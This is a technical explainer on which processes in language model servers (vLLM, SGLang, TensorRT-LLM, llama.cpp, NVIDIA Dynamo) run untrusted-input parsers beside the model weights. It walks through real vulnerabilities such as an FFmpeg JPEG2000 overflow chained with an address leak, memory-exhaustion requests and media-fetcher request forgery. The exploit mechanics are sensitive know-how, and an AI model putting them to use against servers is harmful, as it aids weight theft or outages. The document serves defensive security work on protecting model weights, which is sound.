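# Input parsing code running in the same process as model weights

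## How a language model server handles a request

A language model server is a computer that runs a trained language model and answers requests sent over a network. It uses a program called a serving engine, which loads the model, accepts requests, runs the model on them and sends back the answers. vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and llama.cpp are well-known open-source engines. The model works only on numbers, while a request consists of text, web addresses, schemas and files, so a lot of ordinary code is needed to translate in both directions. That code consists mostly of parsers, in the broad sense of any code that turns outside data into structures the program can use.

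Parsers have long been a weak point in software because they read data written by strangers. On a language model server, they also tend to run in or beside the process that holds the model's weights.

### What the weights are

Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, uses the word for all of a model's learnable parameters and counts them as the core of a developer's work. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up roughly 810 gigabytes, by the figures in vLLM's *Architecture Overview*. That is a lot to move over a network, but it fits on one hard drive.

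Someone who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities without doing the research, and can strip out its safeguards with relatively few training examples (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). A company can cancel a stolen password, but it can't disable stolen weights, which work on any suitable hardware and can be copied again. One advantage for the defender is that weights are a discrete digital object that an organisation can keep on a few secured servers, whereas research know-how spreads through conversations and documents (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

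The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The case for protecting weights therefore rests mainly on how bad a theft would be and how exposed the servers are.

### Processes, accounts and bugs

A process is a running program together with the memory that the operating system has given it. Two processes on one machine ordinarily cannot read each other's memory, but code within a single process shares memory. Most programs load libraries, which are collections of code that other people wrote, and every function in every library can reach the same memory. Threads, the parallel strands of work within a process, share it too. By default, vLLM loads pictures and videos in eight threads, which may well make loading faster but does not isolate the loading code from the rest of the process's memory.

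Each process also runs under a user account, which need not belong to a person. The operating system checks this account when the process tries to open a file or use a device. Two processes under the same account have separate memory but can open the same files. *Security*, vLLM's guide for operators, warns that on Linux a process may also be able to read another's credentials (such as access tokens and storage keys) if both run under the same account.

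A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory outside the intended buffer. Suppose a video file declares frames of 100 by 100 pixels at one byte per pixel, so the decoder reserves 10,000 bytes. If the file then supplies 40,000 bytes for the first frame and the decoder doesn't check the size, it writes the extra 30,000 bytes over whatever is next in memory. This usually crashes the program. But the neighbouring memory may hold the address of the instructions the program will run next, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can replace that address with another. A bug that lets the program read outside the buffer can leak the contents of memory to the attacker.

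In remote code execution, an attacker on the network makes the server run code the attacker chose. Memory-safety bugs can allow this, and so can file formats that can run code when a file is loaded. vLLM uses such formats for its cache files and does not verify their integrity cryptographically. The vLLM project tells operators to guard the cache directory as carefully as the installation itself.

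Injected code has all the access of the process it runs in, because operating systems grant rights to processes and don't track whether an instruction came from the programmer or from a video file. The code can read all of the process's memory, open any file the process can open, and use its network connections. If the process holds the weights, the code can copy them. A flaw in a library that only resizes pictures can therefore be as dangerous as a flaw in the code that loads the model, if both run in the same process.

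Denial of service is a lesser harm than theft of the weights, because an operator can restart a crashed server but can't undo the theft. The attacker makes the server crash, hang or become too slow to use, without needing to inject code. In vLLM, for example, a client may send an embedding payload, a block of numbers that takes the place of text or a picture. The block declares its own shape, so a few hundred bytes can expand into hundreds of gigabytes of memory. vLLM now checks the declared size before expanding the block. It also limits media, by default to 256 megabytes per download and about 179 million pixels per picture. When judging how much a given parser matters, it makes sense to consider denial of service and weight theft separately.

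### One request from arrival to answer

Suppose a user of a travel app sends the chat message "Where was this filmed, and what should I pack?" with a link to a video. Before passing the message to the server, the app adds a JSON schema and a tool definition. JSON is a common text format for structured data, and this schema requires an answer with two fields, `place` and `advice`. The tool, `get_weather`, is an example from vLLM's *Tool Calling* and takes a location and a unit of temperature. The model can only write out the tool's name and arguments, and the app, not the server, runs the tool. In this example, the model may call the tool first, and the schema applies to its final answer.

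The request arrives over HTTP. A web framework reads the headers, and a JSON parser turns the body into strings, numbers and lists. The requester controls every byte of both and doesn't always need an API key. vLLM's key setting covers addresses that begin with `/v1` and a few other prefixes, but `/invocations` leads to the same inference functions without a key unless the operator blocks it with a proxy in front of the server.

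The server then applies the chat template, a small program that joins the messages into one text and marks who wrote what. vLLM cannot serve chat requests without a template, which usually comes with the model's files, according to vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs*. By default, the engine also adds the tool definitions to this text. Two outside parties therefore contribute to this step. The requester writes the messages and tool definitions, and the model's publisher writes the template.

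The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in the model's vocabulary. The requester supplies the text, and the model's publisher supplies the vocabulary.

The server handles the video link separately, downloading the file itself within 30 seconds unless the operator sets another limit. Whoever runs the machine at that address controls the file's contents, and may be unknown to both the user who supplied the link and the operator. The address can do harm even before the server receives any data. GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through MediaConnector class* (2025) records a high-severity flaw in vLLM's media fetcher. Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make a server contact addresses that the attacker could not reach directly, such as services on the operator's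 internal network. vLLM advises operators to list the domains from which the server may fetch media.

Once the server has the video file, vLLM can decode it with any of four libraries: OpenCV (the default), PyAV, TorchCodec or PyNvVideoCodec. The library returns a selection of frames. Video is probably the most complex format in the request, and vLLM passes the untrusted file to the decoder unmodified.

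The server passes the JSON schema to a grammar engine, code that restricts the model's next token to those the schema allows. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* describes this feature as on by default. Clients can also send regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) and complete grammars, which can define a simplified version of the database language SQL. The client is then sending something close to source code, which the server compiles. Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, a walk through vLLM's code as of August 2025, notes that third parties wrote the compilers, such as xgrammar. Compilation runs in the background while the request waits for it to finish.

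The model runs only at this point. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, the engine picks one token, and the cycle repeats with that token added. If a schema applies, the grammar engine supplies a bitmask before each pick, with one bit per vocabulary token marking whether it is allowed. The mask has to change as the answer grows, because what may follow an opening brace in JSON depends on the fields already written (Red Hat, 2025). The code that makes the mask therefore reads both the requester's schema and the model's output.

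After each pick, the detokenizer turns the token's number back into text. If the request includes tools, a tool-call parser searches that text for function names and arguments. Both process the model's output. A requester can ask a model to repeat a given string, and a message hidden in the video might also steer the output, so a careful operator will assume that an attacker chooses this text too. In vLLM's `auto` mode, unless a tool definition specifies strict checking, the model generates freely and the parser has to find the calls in raw and occasionally malformed text.

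In the example, the parser finds a call to `get_weather` with the name of a town. The app looks up the weather and sends the conversation back to the server with the result, and the server repeats the same steps. A weather report poses little risk, but a tool that fetches web pages would add another stranger's text to the request.

### Once per request or once per token

Users notice two delays. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Inter-token latency is the delay between one output token and the next. Gordic defines the total time for an answer as the time to first token plus all the inter-token latencies.

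How often a parser runs matters because moving it into another process adds a delay each time data crosses between the two. If one round trip takes time *c* and the answer has *n* tokens, a parser that runs once per request adds *c* to the time to first token, while one that runs at every token can add up to *n* × *c* to the whole answer. With a round trip of one millisecond (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic) and an answer of 500 tokens, the first parser adds one millisecond and the second adds up to half a second.

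The HTTP and JSON parsers, the chat template, the tokenizer and the media decoder all run before the model generates the first token. So does the grammar compiler, at least when the schema applies from the start of the answer. Some of these steps are already slow. A video download may take many seconds, and compiling a tool's schema for the first time can take several seconds or more, after which the engine keeps the result for later requests. An extra millisecond would be hard to notice next to these delays. It would be a larger share of the wait for a short text prompt with no media or schema, but it would be added only once per request.

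The engine cannot pick the next token until the token mask is ready. Engines also run many users' requests through the model together, so a late mask for one request can delay the others. The detokenizer also runs at every token, as does the tool-call parser when the server streams its answer. But their results go to the client, and the GPU can usually start on the next token in the meantime. If the client has specified a string at which the answer should stop, however, the server has to check the text for that string before the engine can end the answer.

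The *n* × *c* figure is therefore an upper bound, and an engine that overlaps the crossing with GPU work may lose much less time.

vLLM already divides its work among several processes, to "separate concerns and maximize throughput". That is a boundary set up for speed. It may leave both sides under the same account, able to open the same files, and each trusting whatever the other sends. A boundary set up for security has to start from the assumption that an attacker already controls the parser's side, and has to hold anyway. Which parsers, then, should an operator separate from the weights, by what kind of boundary, and at what price in delay?

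## Which process runs the parsers and which holds the weights

Some parsers already run in a separate process from the weights, because engines split the work between processes for speed. Which parsers these are depends on the engine, its settings and, in vLLM's case, the number of GPUs.

### vLLM on several GPUs

vLLM documents three main kinds of process. The API server process takes HTTP requests, tokenizes text, loads media in its eight threads and streams answers back. The engine core process picks the requests that the model works on at each step. It also manages the KV cache, which stores attention state so that the model need not recompute it for every new token. Each GPU worker process loads weights onto one GPU and runs the model there.

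In the travel app's request, the video file should therefore stay in the API server process. That process turns the decoded frames into arrays of numbers and sends them, along with the prompt's token numbers, to the engine core through ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between processes. The engine core sends the work to the GPU workers. New token numbers come back the same way, and the detokenizer and the tool-call parser run on the API server's side.

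A vLLM server that spreads one model over four GPUs runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four GPU workers. In general, it runs *A* + *D* + *N* processes for *A* API servers, *D* copies of the model and *N* GPUs, plus a coordinator if there is more than one copy. By default, vLLM starts as many API servers as there are copies, so four copies on eight GPUs take 4 + 4 + 8 + 1 = 17 processes. Every API server connects to every engine core, so an attacker who takes over one API server process can send messages to all four copies.

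When a model is split across GPUs, each GPU worker holds only its share. The 810-gigabyte model in vLLM's overview, for instance, runs on sixteen GPUs, so each worker loads about 50 gigabytes. Someone who could read one worker's memory would get a sixteenth of the model, which is probably not much use without the rest.

The grammar engine runs in the engine core, which at startup creates what vLLM's source code calls the structured output manager. The manager compiles each request's schema in a pool of threads and fills in the token bitmask at every step. It then converts the mask into a plain array because, according to vLLM's code comments, that form is efficient to send to the GPU workers. The workers receive the mask, so they don't need to compile the schema. With several GPUs, an attacker who exploited a flaw in a grammar compiler would be in the process that directs the workers, but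 that process does not have the weights in its own memory.

The structured output manager also loads a second copy of the tokenizer, since a grammar engine needs the text that each token stands for. If the operator has configured a reasoning parser, which finds where a model's thinking ends and its answer begins, the manager runs that as well. Schemas are tested on the API server's side before the engine core compiles them. vLLM's tokenizer and grammar code may therefore each run in two places. The second tokenizer is less of a concern than it might seem, because it reads vocabulary files from the model's publisher, and the requester's prompt has already been converted to numbers by the time it arrives.

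### The single-GPU exception

For a server with one GPU, the source code gives a different result from the formula above, which gives three processes: an API server, an engine core and a worker. The architecture overview also states that there is one worker process per GPU.

The engine core reaches its workers through a component called an executor. If the operator doesn't name an executor, as most presumably don't, vLLM's configuration code chooses one based on how many GPUs the deployment will use, including those for extra copies of the model. For more than one GPU, it selects `mp`, the multiprocess executor, except in certain set-ups for Google's TPU chips and in deployments that run under Ray, a framework for spreading Python programs over many machines. For exactly one GPU, it selects `uni`, the single-process executor.

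vLLM's single-process executor starts no new process. It creates a worker object, then uses ordinary function calls to make the worker set up the GPU and load the model. It adds at most one thread, for collecting results. The engine core constructs both this executor and the structured output manager. On one GPU, therefore, the scheduler, the grammar engine and the weights are all in the engine core process, and the server has two processes instead of three.

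The documentation and the code agree if "worker" means a role. There is always one worker per GPU, but it has its own process only if the executor starts one. The overview describes the multiprocess case and points readers to the multiprocess executor's file for the worker's code. Gordic found the same difference in the August 2025 code. The multiprocess executor sends each worker a request to run the model through a queue in shared memory, while the single-process executor calls the worker directly.

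At two bytes per parameter, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the KV cache also needs room. Compressed weights and larger GPUs raise the limit. The most valuable models are mostly too big for one GPU, so the exception doesn't apply to them, but it can apply to companies' servers as well as hobbyists' machines. Gordic points out that an operator who wants more copies of an ordinary model can run independent vLLM servers and balance the load among them. A company that serves a mid-sized model from a hundred such servers, with one GPU each, runs the grammar engine in the same process as the weights on every server. If the same company used vLLM's built-in support for multiple copies, the count would be above one and the rule would normally select the multiprocess executor.

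An operator with one GPU may be able to move the weights out of the process that runs the grammar engine by changing the setting to `mp`. The rule applies only when the operator has left the setting empty, and the configuration code accepts `mp` on a single machine. The multiprocess executor starts one process per GPU, so this operator should get one separate worker. Both processes would still run under the same user account unless the operator changed that too.

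### Configurations that put everything in one process

vLLM also works as a Python library, without a web server. A script passes it a list of prompts and gets a list of answers. If the script sets the variable `VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING` to 0, as Gordic does in his introductory example, the engine core runs inside the script's own process. On one GPU the worker does too. The tokenizer, the media decoder, the grammar engine and the weights then share memory with one another and with whatever else the script has loaded.

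Nobody on the network can connect to such a script, but an attacker can still reach its parsers through the files it processes. Gordic lists data cleaning and processing among the typical offline jobs, and a job that cleans web pages or labels pictures constantly parses strangers' files. The attacker has to wait for the job to pick up the file and can't easily watch the result. This makes an attack harder to carry out, but it doesn't add any separation between the parser and the weights.

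In a related mode, vLLM spreads offline work over several GPUs with `torchrun`, PyTorch's tool for starting many copies of a program, and automatically turns multiprocessing off. Each copy contains a whole engine with one worker, and all the copies process the same prompts in step. This is arguably the worst layout for protecting the weights. Every process would parse a malicious file, and each holds a different share of the model, so the same exploit could collect all the shares.

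Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, which covers an older release, lists a flag with a similar effect for the web server. The flag, `--disable-frontend-multiprocessing`, runs the HTTP frontend in the same process as the engine and is off by default. Start-up scripts tend to stay in use after the server is upgraded, so an operator who relies on the frontend and engine running in separate processes should check the scripts for this flag and find out what it does in the installed version.

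### Why vLLM split its processes

vLLM's developers split the server because the CPU was holding up the GPU. In the announcement of V1, the redesign that introduced the present layout, vLLM gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100, where one step on the GPU can take as little as 5 milliseconds. At that speed the time that a CPU spends on HTTP, scheduling, tokenizing and detokenizing is no longer negligible. If the GPU has to wait for that work, it sits idle for a good part of each step. vLLM had moved the API server into its own process in version 0.6.0, and V1 went further by giving the engine core a loop that does nothing but schedule requests and run the model. Tokenization and media processing could then go on while the GPU was busy. Pictures were a particular problem, since converting them into arrays takes a lot of CPU time.

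Threads can also overlap work, but Python's global interpreter lock is probably the reason for using processes instead. In standard Python, the lock allows only one thread of a process to run Python code at a time, whereas two processes have two interpreters and two locks. The announcement mentions only CPU overhead, not the lock, but other developers have cited the lock explicitly. According to PyTorch's post on Shepherd Model Gateway, a separate program that takes over the CPU work of serving, tokenization under the lock leaves very expensive GPUs idle. Its developers abandoned Python and wrote the gateway in Rust.

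Security is not among the announcement's reasons for this layout, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on it, because developers who split a program for speed will recombine it if that makes it faster. vLLM's earlier design, V0, kept the scheduler in the same process as the first GPU worker to reduce messages between them. V1 separated the two only after its developers had found a way to send the workers just the changes since the last step. The single-GPU exception seems to follow the same reasoning, since one worker needs no coordination and a second process would mostly add messages. These choices are not mistakes, but a later release could move a parser back into the process that holds the weights, and its developers would have no reason to announce the change as a security matter.

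More recent additions to vLLM can separate the parsers further from the weights. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* describes a frontend that needs no GPU and handles tokenization, media processing, detokenization and tool-call parsing, so the engine receives and returns only tokens. The command `vllm launch render` starts such a server (vLLM), which can run on a machine that has never had a copy of the weights. Its listed aims are again practical, such as letting other programs reuse vLLM's preprocessing. Grammar compilation is not listed among the frontend's tasks, so it presumably stays in the engine core.

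vLLM also has an optional frontend in Rust, which replaces the Python serving layer and starts the Python engine as a subprocess. The project has kept its source in the main repository since version 0.23.0, according to vLLM's *Rust Frontend (experimental)*. Rust rules out most memory-safety bugs in code written in it, though not in any C or C++ library that such code calls.

### SGLang

SGLang also uses several processes. The main process runs the HTTP server and tokenizes requests, while a scheduler and a detokenizer run as subprocesses, according to Mintlify's *Engine*, a reference page for SGLang's Python interface. *Life of a Request in SGLang*, an independent walk through the code, adds that the main process applies chat templates and processes media. This resembles vLLM, except that SGLang's scheduler process also contains the model worker and therefore the weights. *SGLang LoRA Deep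 Dive* shows the same arrangement, with one scheduler process for each GPU when four GPUs share a model.

SGLang's scheduler keeps requests in a separate queue until their schema or grammar is ready, then moves them to the ordinary queue. The grammar engine therefore runs in the process that holds the weights, whether the model uses one GPU or several. This layout is normal in SGLang but an exception in vLLM. When several GPUs share a model, each has its own scheduler, which probably needs its own compiled copy of the grammar. If so, a malicious schema reaches every process that holds part of the model.

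With four GPUs, SGLang runs six processes: one main process, four schedulers and one detokenizer. vLLM also runs six, so an operator could not tell the two engines apart just by counting processes in a system monitor.

The tool-call parser most likely runs in SGLang's main process, because it works on text, and the detokenizer sends text to the main process, not back to the scheduler.

### TensorRT-LLM, Triton and llama.cpp

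The layouts of these three programs are less certain than those above because they are based on the projects' general design in 2025, rather than a particular document or release. An operator should check them against the version in use.

TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's engine for its GPUs. When it runs by itself, a Python frontend handles HTTP, tokenization, media and tool calls, and separate worker processes hold the weights. The grammar engine runs in the workers, a layout close to SGLang's.

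Many companies run TensorRT-LLM under Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose model server, which can chain models together. A common chain has a Python step that tokenizes, the TensorRT-LLM engine, and another Python step that detokenizes. Triton runs each Python step in its own process, so the tokenizer is separate from the weights, as is a media decoder if the operator puts it in a Python step. Triton loads the engine as a library into its main server process, which also accepts requests from the network. The HTTP code may therefore share a process with the weights, whereas vLLM keeps them in separate processes. With several GPUs, additional processes hold some of the weights.

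llama.cpp's server is the simplest case. It is one C++ program that contains the HTTP code, tokenizer, picture and audio decoders, grammar code and tool-call parser, and it loads the weights into the same process. A newer mode can start several servers and pass requests on to them, but each of these is again a complete server with its own parsers and its own weights. This fits the explanation for vLLM's split. C++ has no interpreter lock, so llama.cpp can use threads to keep many CPU cores busy, and its developers have had little reason of speed to use more processes.

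### A frontend that reads the media and then passes it on

Large deployments often put another program in front of the engines. NVIDIA Dynamo, for example, accepts requests in a frontend and sends each to one of many workers, which run vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM. For text, this largely separates the parsers in the frontend from the weights in the workers. The frontend, written in Rust, tokenizes by default and passes token IDs to SGLang, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Guide*. An operator who needs a tool-call parser that the Rust code lacks can have the frontend run vLLM's Python version instead (NVIDIA's *vLLM Chat Processor*).

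Media works differently, as NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* explains. The frontend computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each media item so that it can send a repeated picture to a worker that has already processed it. By default it hashes the web address, or the encoded data if the picture is inside the request, without opening the picture. It then forwards the original reference with the hash attached. The worker downloads and decodes the file, so the dangerous part of the work still happens there.

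How close the decoder runs to the weights depends on the engine. According to NVIDIA's *Overall Architecture*, the usual kind of worker runs in the same process as the inference engine. An experimental alternative runs the engine as a separate server beside the worker. With vLLM, the engine core can still run as a separate process inside the worker, so the decoder may not share memory with the weights. The decoder still runs on the GPU machine, in the same part of the system as the weights.

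Operators can move media decoding into the frontend. In one option, the frontend decodes the media and hashes the decoded content, which Dynamo requires for exact routing of videos. In another, the frontend runs vLLM's complete media processor and sends the results to the worker through shared memory or over the network. NVIDIA's *vLLM Local Deployment Examples* includes a recipe with media preprocessing in the frontend, recommended as the baseline for images and video.

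Even then, the worker keeps its decoder and sometimes uses it. If the transfer of processed media fails, the worker can fall back on the original file. A second case is more troubling. vLLM lets clients attach their own identifier to an image so that later requests can refer to the cached copy. When the full processor runs in the frontend and a request includes such an identifier, Dynamo leaves the media processing to the worker, which holds the cache. As documented, a client can therefore move decoding back to the GPU machine by adding one field to the request. This behaviour is sensible for caching, but a security boundary could not let the client choose where decoding happens.

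Dynamo can also split the model's work among specialised workers, but this doesn't always keep media decoding away from the language-model weights. A separate encoding worker takes only images, and videos go to the worker that runs the language model. If one worker reads the prompt and another generates the answer, both load the video and audio files, so the same untrusted file is decoded twice, each time on a worker that holds language-model weights. Workers reject all media unless the operator starts them with `--enable-multimodal`, a requirement NVIDIA says is there to prevent unintended processing of untrusted data.

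### The layouts side by side

Each cell shows the process where the component does its main work on a request. Settings are the defaults unless the first column lists others.

| Engine | Tokenizer | Media decoder | Grammar engine | Tool-call parser | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM server, several GPUs | API server | API server | Engine core | API server | GPU workers |
| vLLM server, one GPU | API server | API server | **Engine core** | API server | **Engine core** |
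| vLLM offline, one GPU, multiprocessing off | **Caller's script** | **Caller's script** | **Caller's script** | **Caller's script**, if used | **Caller's script** |
| SGLang | Main process | Main process | **Scheduler** | Main process (inferred) | **Scheduler**, one per GPU |
| TensorRT-LLM alone (less certain) | Frontend | Frontend | **Worker** | Frontend | **Worker** |
| TensorRT-LLM under Triton (less certain) | Python step | Python step, if so configured | **Engine, in Triton's main process** | Depends on the frontend | **Engine, in Triton's main process**; further processes with several GPUs |
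| llama.cpp server (less certain) | **Server** | **Server** | **Server** | **Server** | **Server** |
| Dynamo with vLLM workers | Frontend | Worker | Engine core, inside the worker | Frontend | Inside the worker, placed as in vLLM |

Bold type marks a parser that shares a process with the weights.

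## Image, video and audio decoders

The choice of process for decoding media matters more or less depending on how decoders fail and whether a failure spreads beyond the process where it starts.

### What a decoder does

A video container, such as AVI, MOV or MKV, packs pictures, sound and their timing into one file and records the codec, or compression method, used for each stream. H.264 and VP9 are common video codecs. A decoding library opens the container, looks up the codec and runs the matching decoder on the compressed data. Picture and sound files are usually simpler, but they also start with a header that describes the data after it.

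Whoever makes a file chooses which decoder runs. FFmpeg, the library behind most video software, has roughly 1.5 million lines of C and reads hundreds of formats, according to *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, an account by the security company depthfirst of its own bug hunt. Few people will encounter most of these formats, but the standard build includes decoders for them, so an attacker can target the weakest one.

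The decoder reserves memory for a frame before filling it, using dimensions it reads from the file. Most video stores brightness and colour separately. The brightness plane has one value per pixel. The two colour planes usually have half the width and half the height, so each needs a quarter of the memory. The decoder calculates these sizes when it reserves the memory and again, often in a different part of the code, when it writes the pixels. If an unusual header makes the two calculations disagree, the decoder can write past the end of a buffer.

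Programmers choose C and C++ for decoders because a decoder may process many millions of pixels a second. These languages do not check each write against the size of the buffer, so programmers have to add the checks themselves. The code that opens containers has the same weakness. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* records a flaw in FFmpeg's reader for the DHAV container. The reader took a position from the file without checking it and read 16 bytes past the end of a one-megabyte buffer.

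Media decoders have a long history of bugs. In January 2014, Google's security blog pointed readers to posts titled "FFmpeg and a thousand fixes" (Google, 2014). Researchers have since fuzzed FFmpeg heavily, feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes, and they are still finding flaws.

### A leaked address and an overflow in vLLM

CVE-2026-22778 is a vulnerability that let a stranger run commands on a vLLM server by sending it a link to a video. The attack combined an information leak with a memory-safety bug. The vulnerability affects vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, and its severity score is 9.8 out of 10.

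To turn a memory-safety bug into remote code execution, an attacker usually needs to know where code and data are in the program's memory. Operating systems make this difficult with address space layout randomization (ASLR), which puts the parts of a program at random addresses each time it starts. A wrong guess normally just crashes the program.

vLLM's error messages weakened the defence. When a client sent an invalid picture, Pillow, the Python library that reads pictures, produced an error message containing the memory address of the object that held the data. vLLM passed this message back to the client. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, the leak cut the number of guesses from about 4 billion to about 8. That amounts to giving away 29 of 32 random bits.

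The memory-safety bug was in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that can also store video frames. A JPEG2000 file can declare which channel holds brightness and which hold colour. FFmpeg reserved memory for the usual arrangement but followed the file's declaration when it wrote the pixels. A file with an unusual declaration could therefore make FFmpeg write the full-size brightness channel into a quarter-size colour buffer. For a frame of 150 by 64 pixels, the decoder wrote 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte buffer, so 7,200 bytes overwrote the memory after it.

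In general the overflow is three-quarters of the number of pixels. By the advisory's own formula, it grows in proportion to the pixel count, not "exponentially" as the advisory states. The memory after the buffer can include the address of a function that FFmpeg calls later, and the attacker knew from the leak roughly what to replace it with.

Each bug was less serious alone. The leak revealed only a memory address. MITRE's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000* (2025) shows that Google, which registered the FFmpeg flaw as CVE-2025-9951, scored it 7.2 and rated the attack complexity as high. The vLLM entry lists the complexity as low. The two scores use different versions of the scale, so the gap between them means little, but the complexity ratings probably differ because of the address leak.

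vLLM was exposed to a flaw that FFmpeg's developers already knew about. Someone reported it on 4 August 2025 and it became public on 8 September, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951*, and FFmpeg 8.0 does not have it. But vLLM decodes video with OpenCV by default, and the OpenCV package carried its own copy of FFmpeg, from the 5.1 series. An operator who updated the system's FFmpeg would not have changed that copy. System copies did not all get a fix either. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for the 24.04 release, while for 18.04, 20.04 and 22.04 the maintainers judged the change "too intrusive" to carry back.

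The fix in vLLM 0.14.1 removes the sensitive detail from image error messages, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-22778*. This breaks the attack chain, but removing that detail does not fix the overflow, so it makes sense for operators to also check which FFmpeg version their installed OpenCV contains.

The attack worked only on servers that offered a video model. A server for an image-only model might still have leaked an address, but it gave the attacker no way to reach the video decoder. Servers with a video model were vulnerable under default settings, and setting an API key did not protect them because the attack also worked through `/invocations`. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw as critical and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards.

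The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in a 3 February 2026 note attached to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), but judged that attackers could automate the attack. The note was written within days of publication, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

### Which process the overflow happened in

Every affected version came after 0.6.0, in which vLLM's developers moved the API server into a separate process. According to the advisory, the video passes from the code that handles chat requests to the media fetcher and then to OpenCV, all on the API server's side. So on an ordinary vLLM web server, the overflow damaged the API server's memory but could not write directly into the memory of the engine core or the GPU workers, where the weights are.

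The exceptions are set-ups that combine these processes into one, such as an offline script with multiprocessing off and one GPU. In those set-ups, the decoder would have overwritten memory in the same process as the weights.

Red Hat describes the outcome of a successful attack as "full compromise of the affected system". This is consistent with the boundary inside vLLM, which kept the overflow itself away from the weights but was set up for speed and never meant to stop what an attacker does next. The attacker's commands run with all the rights of the API server's account, which may well be able to read the weights on disk.

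### Crashes and silent damage

In June 2026 the security company JFrog published another FFmpeg flaw, CVE-2026-8461, and tested it against vLLM. The bug is in the decoder for MagicYUV, a video-editing codec. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) traces it to a difference in rounding. MagicYUV cuts each frame into horizontal slices, and FFmpeg halves the number of rows in each slice to find that slice's share of the colour plane. For example, if a ten-row frame comes in two slices of five, the colour plane has five rows and each slice's share is two and a half. If the decoder rounds both shares up to three, it writes six rows into a buffer made for five. FFmpeg pads its buffers, so the real numbers differ, but the extra row arises in the same way.

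JFrog sent vLLM a malicious file three times, and vLLM crashed each time. In these tests vLLM decoded video with PyAV, which runs FFmpeg inside the calling process. JFrog also ran its own commands on Jellyfin, a home media server, but only after switching ASLR off. The same method did not work on the FFmpeg version that PyAV used on Ubuntu 22.04, because it could not reach the useful targets in memory. JFrog considers other methods possible. The tests therefore demonstrate denial of service on vLLM but not code execution, although the error-message leak shows that an attacker can sometimes get round ASLR.

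According to JFrog, the crash takes down an inference worker. But in vLLM's default layout, the process that crashes should be the API server, and the model stays loaded. This avoids the wait to reload the weights, but if there is only one API server, nobody can use the model until that server restarts. A separate process used only for decoding would limit the damage further, because a crash there would lose only the requests it was handling.

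Jellyfin and another media server, Emby, processed the file without crashing or showing an error, though the decoder had still overwritten memory. JFrog regards this as possibly worse than a crash, because the operator sees no sign of it in the logs and the damage can build up in a program that runs for weeks. A decoder process that exits after each file would at least discard the damaged memory.

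JFrog found an effective precaution in use only at Plex, another media server, whose developers build FFmpeg with just a short list of decoders enabled. A language model server could do the same, as few of its users are likely to send MagicYUV video. Any bugs in the enabled decoders would remain, but an attacker could no longer choose among hundreds of decoders.

### Too many frames, and the wrong picture

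A decoder can also exhaust a server's memory without breaking any memory-safety rule. vLLM lets a client send a video as a series of JPEG pictures inside the request. From version 0.8.0 until 0.19.0, it did not limit the number of pictures, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026). An attacker could fill the memory and crash the server with one request containing thousands of pictures, without logging in. The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5.

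A small file can take up a lot of memory once decoded. A 1920 by 1080 frame at three bytes per pixel needs about 6.2 megabytes however well it compresses, so 5,000 frames need about 31 gigabytes. Limiting the size of each frame doesn't cap the total if the number of frames is unlimited.

A decoder running in a separate process can still cause the model to be killed by using too much memory. All the processes on a machine share the same physical memory, and when Linux runs out, it may kill a different process from the one that used it up. The operator therefore also has to cap the decoder's memory, so that the decoder fails alone and the model keeps running.

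Isolating the decoder would not prevent CVE-2026-12491, in which the decoder works normally but the model receives a different image from the one a person would see. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) lists three causes: vLLM ignored the orientation metadata that cameras add to photos, mishandled one kind of PNG transparency so that faint overlays could become visible, and loaded only the first frame of animated GIFs and PNGs.

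Suppose a company has staff check pictures before a model acts on them. An attacker could send a PNG that looks harmless to the staff but includes an extra line of text when decoded for the model. The severity score of only 4.8 seems fair, since the attacker gains no access to the server. But the wrong pixels are valid data that any process boundary would have to let through, so only fixing the decoder helps.

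### Fetchers, and the attack on LMDeploy

The request-forgery flaw in vLLM's media fetcher has a severity score of 7.1, according to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025). The clearest recorded attack on a model server's media component targeted a flaw of the same kind in LMDeploy, a serving engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

LMDeploy's image loader fetched any web address in a request without checking whether the address was internal. GitHub's central database listed the flaw, CVE-2026-33626, on 21 April 2026. The security company Sysdig then put a vulnerable copy online as a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the listing, although Sysdig had found no published attack code (Sysdig, *CVE-2026-33626*, 2026).

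The attacker used the image loader to explore the network behind the server, sending ten requests in eight minutes. The attacker first pointed the loader at the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can get its own access credentials. In later requests, the attacker tried the usual ports of two databases and an administration page, checked whether the server could reach the outside internet, and tried an LMDeploy command that disconnects parts of a cluster from each other.

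Sysdig observed one session, from one address, against a decoy with nothing to steal, though The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw was under active exploitation. The twelve-hour figure also depends on the starting point used. LMDeploy's maintainers had posted an advisory on their project page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Even so, many companies take longer than that to install an update.

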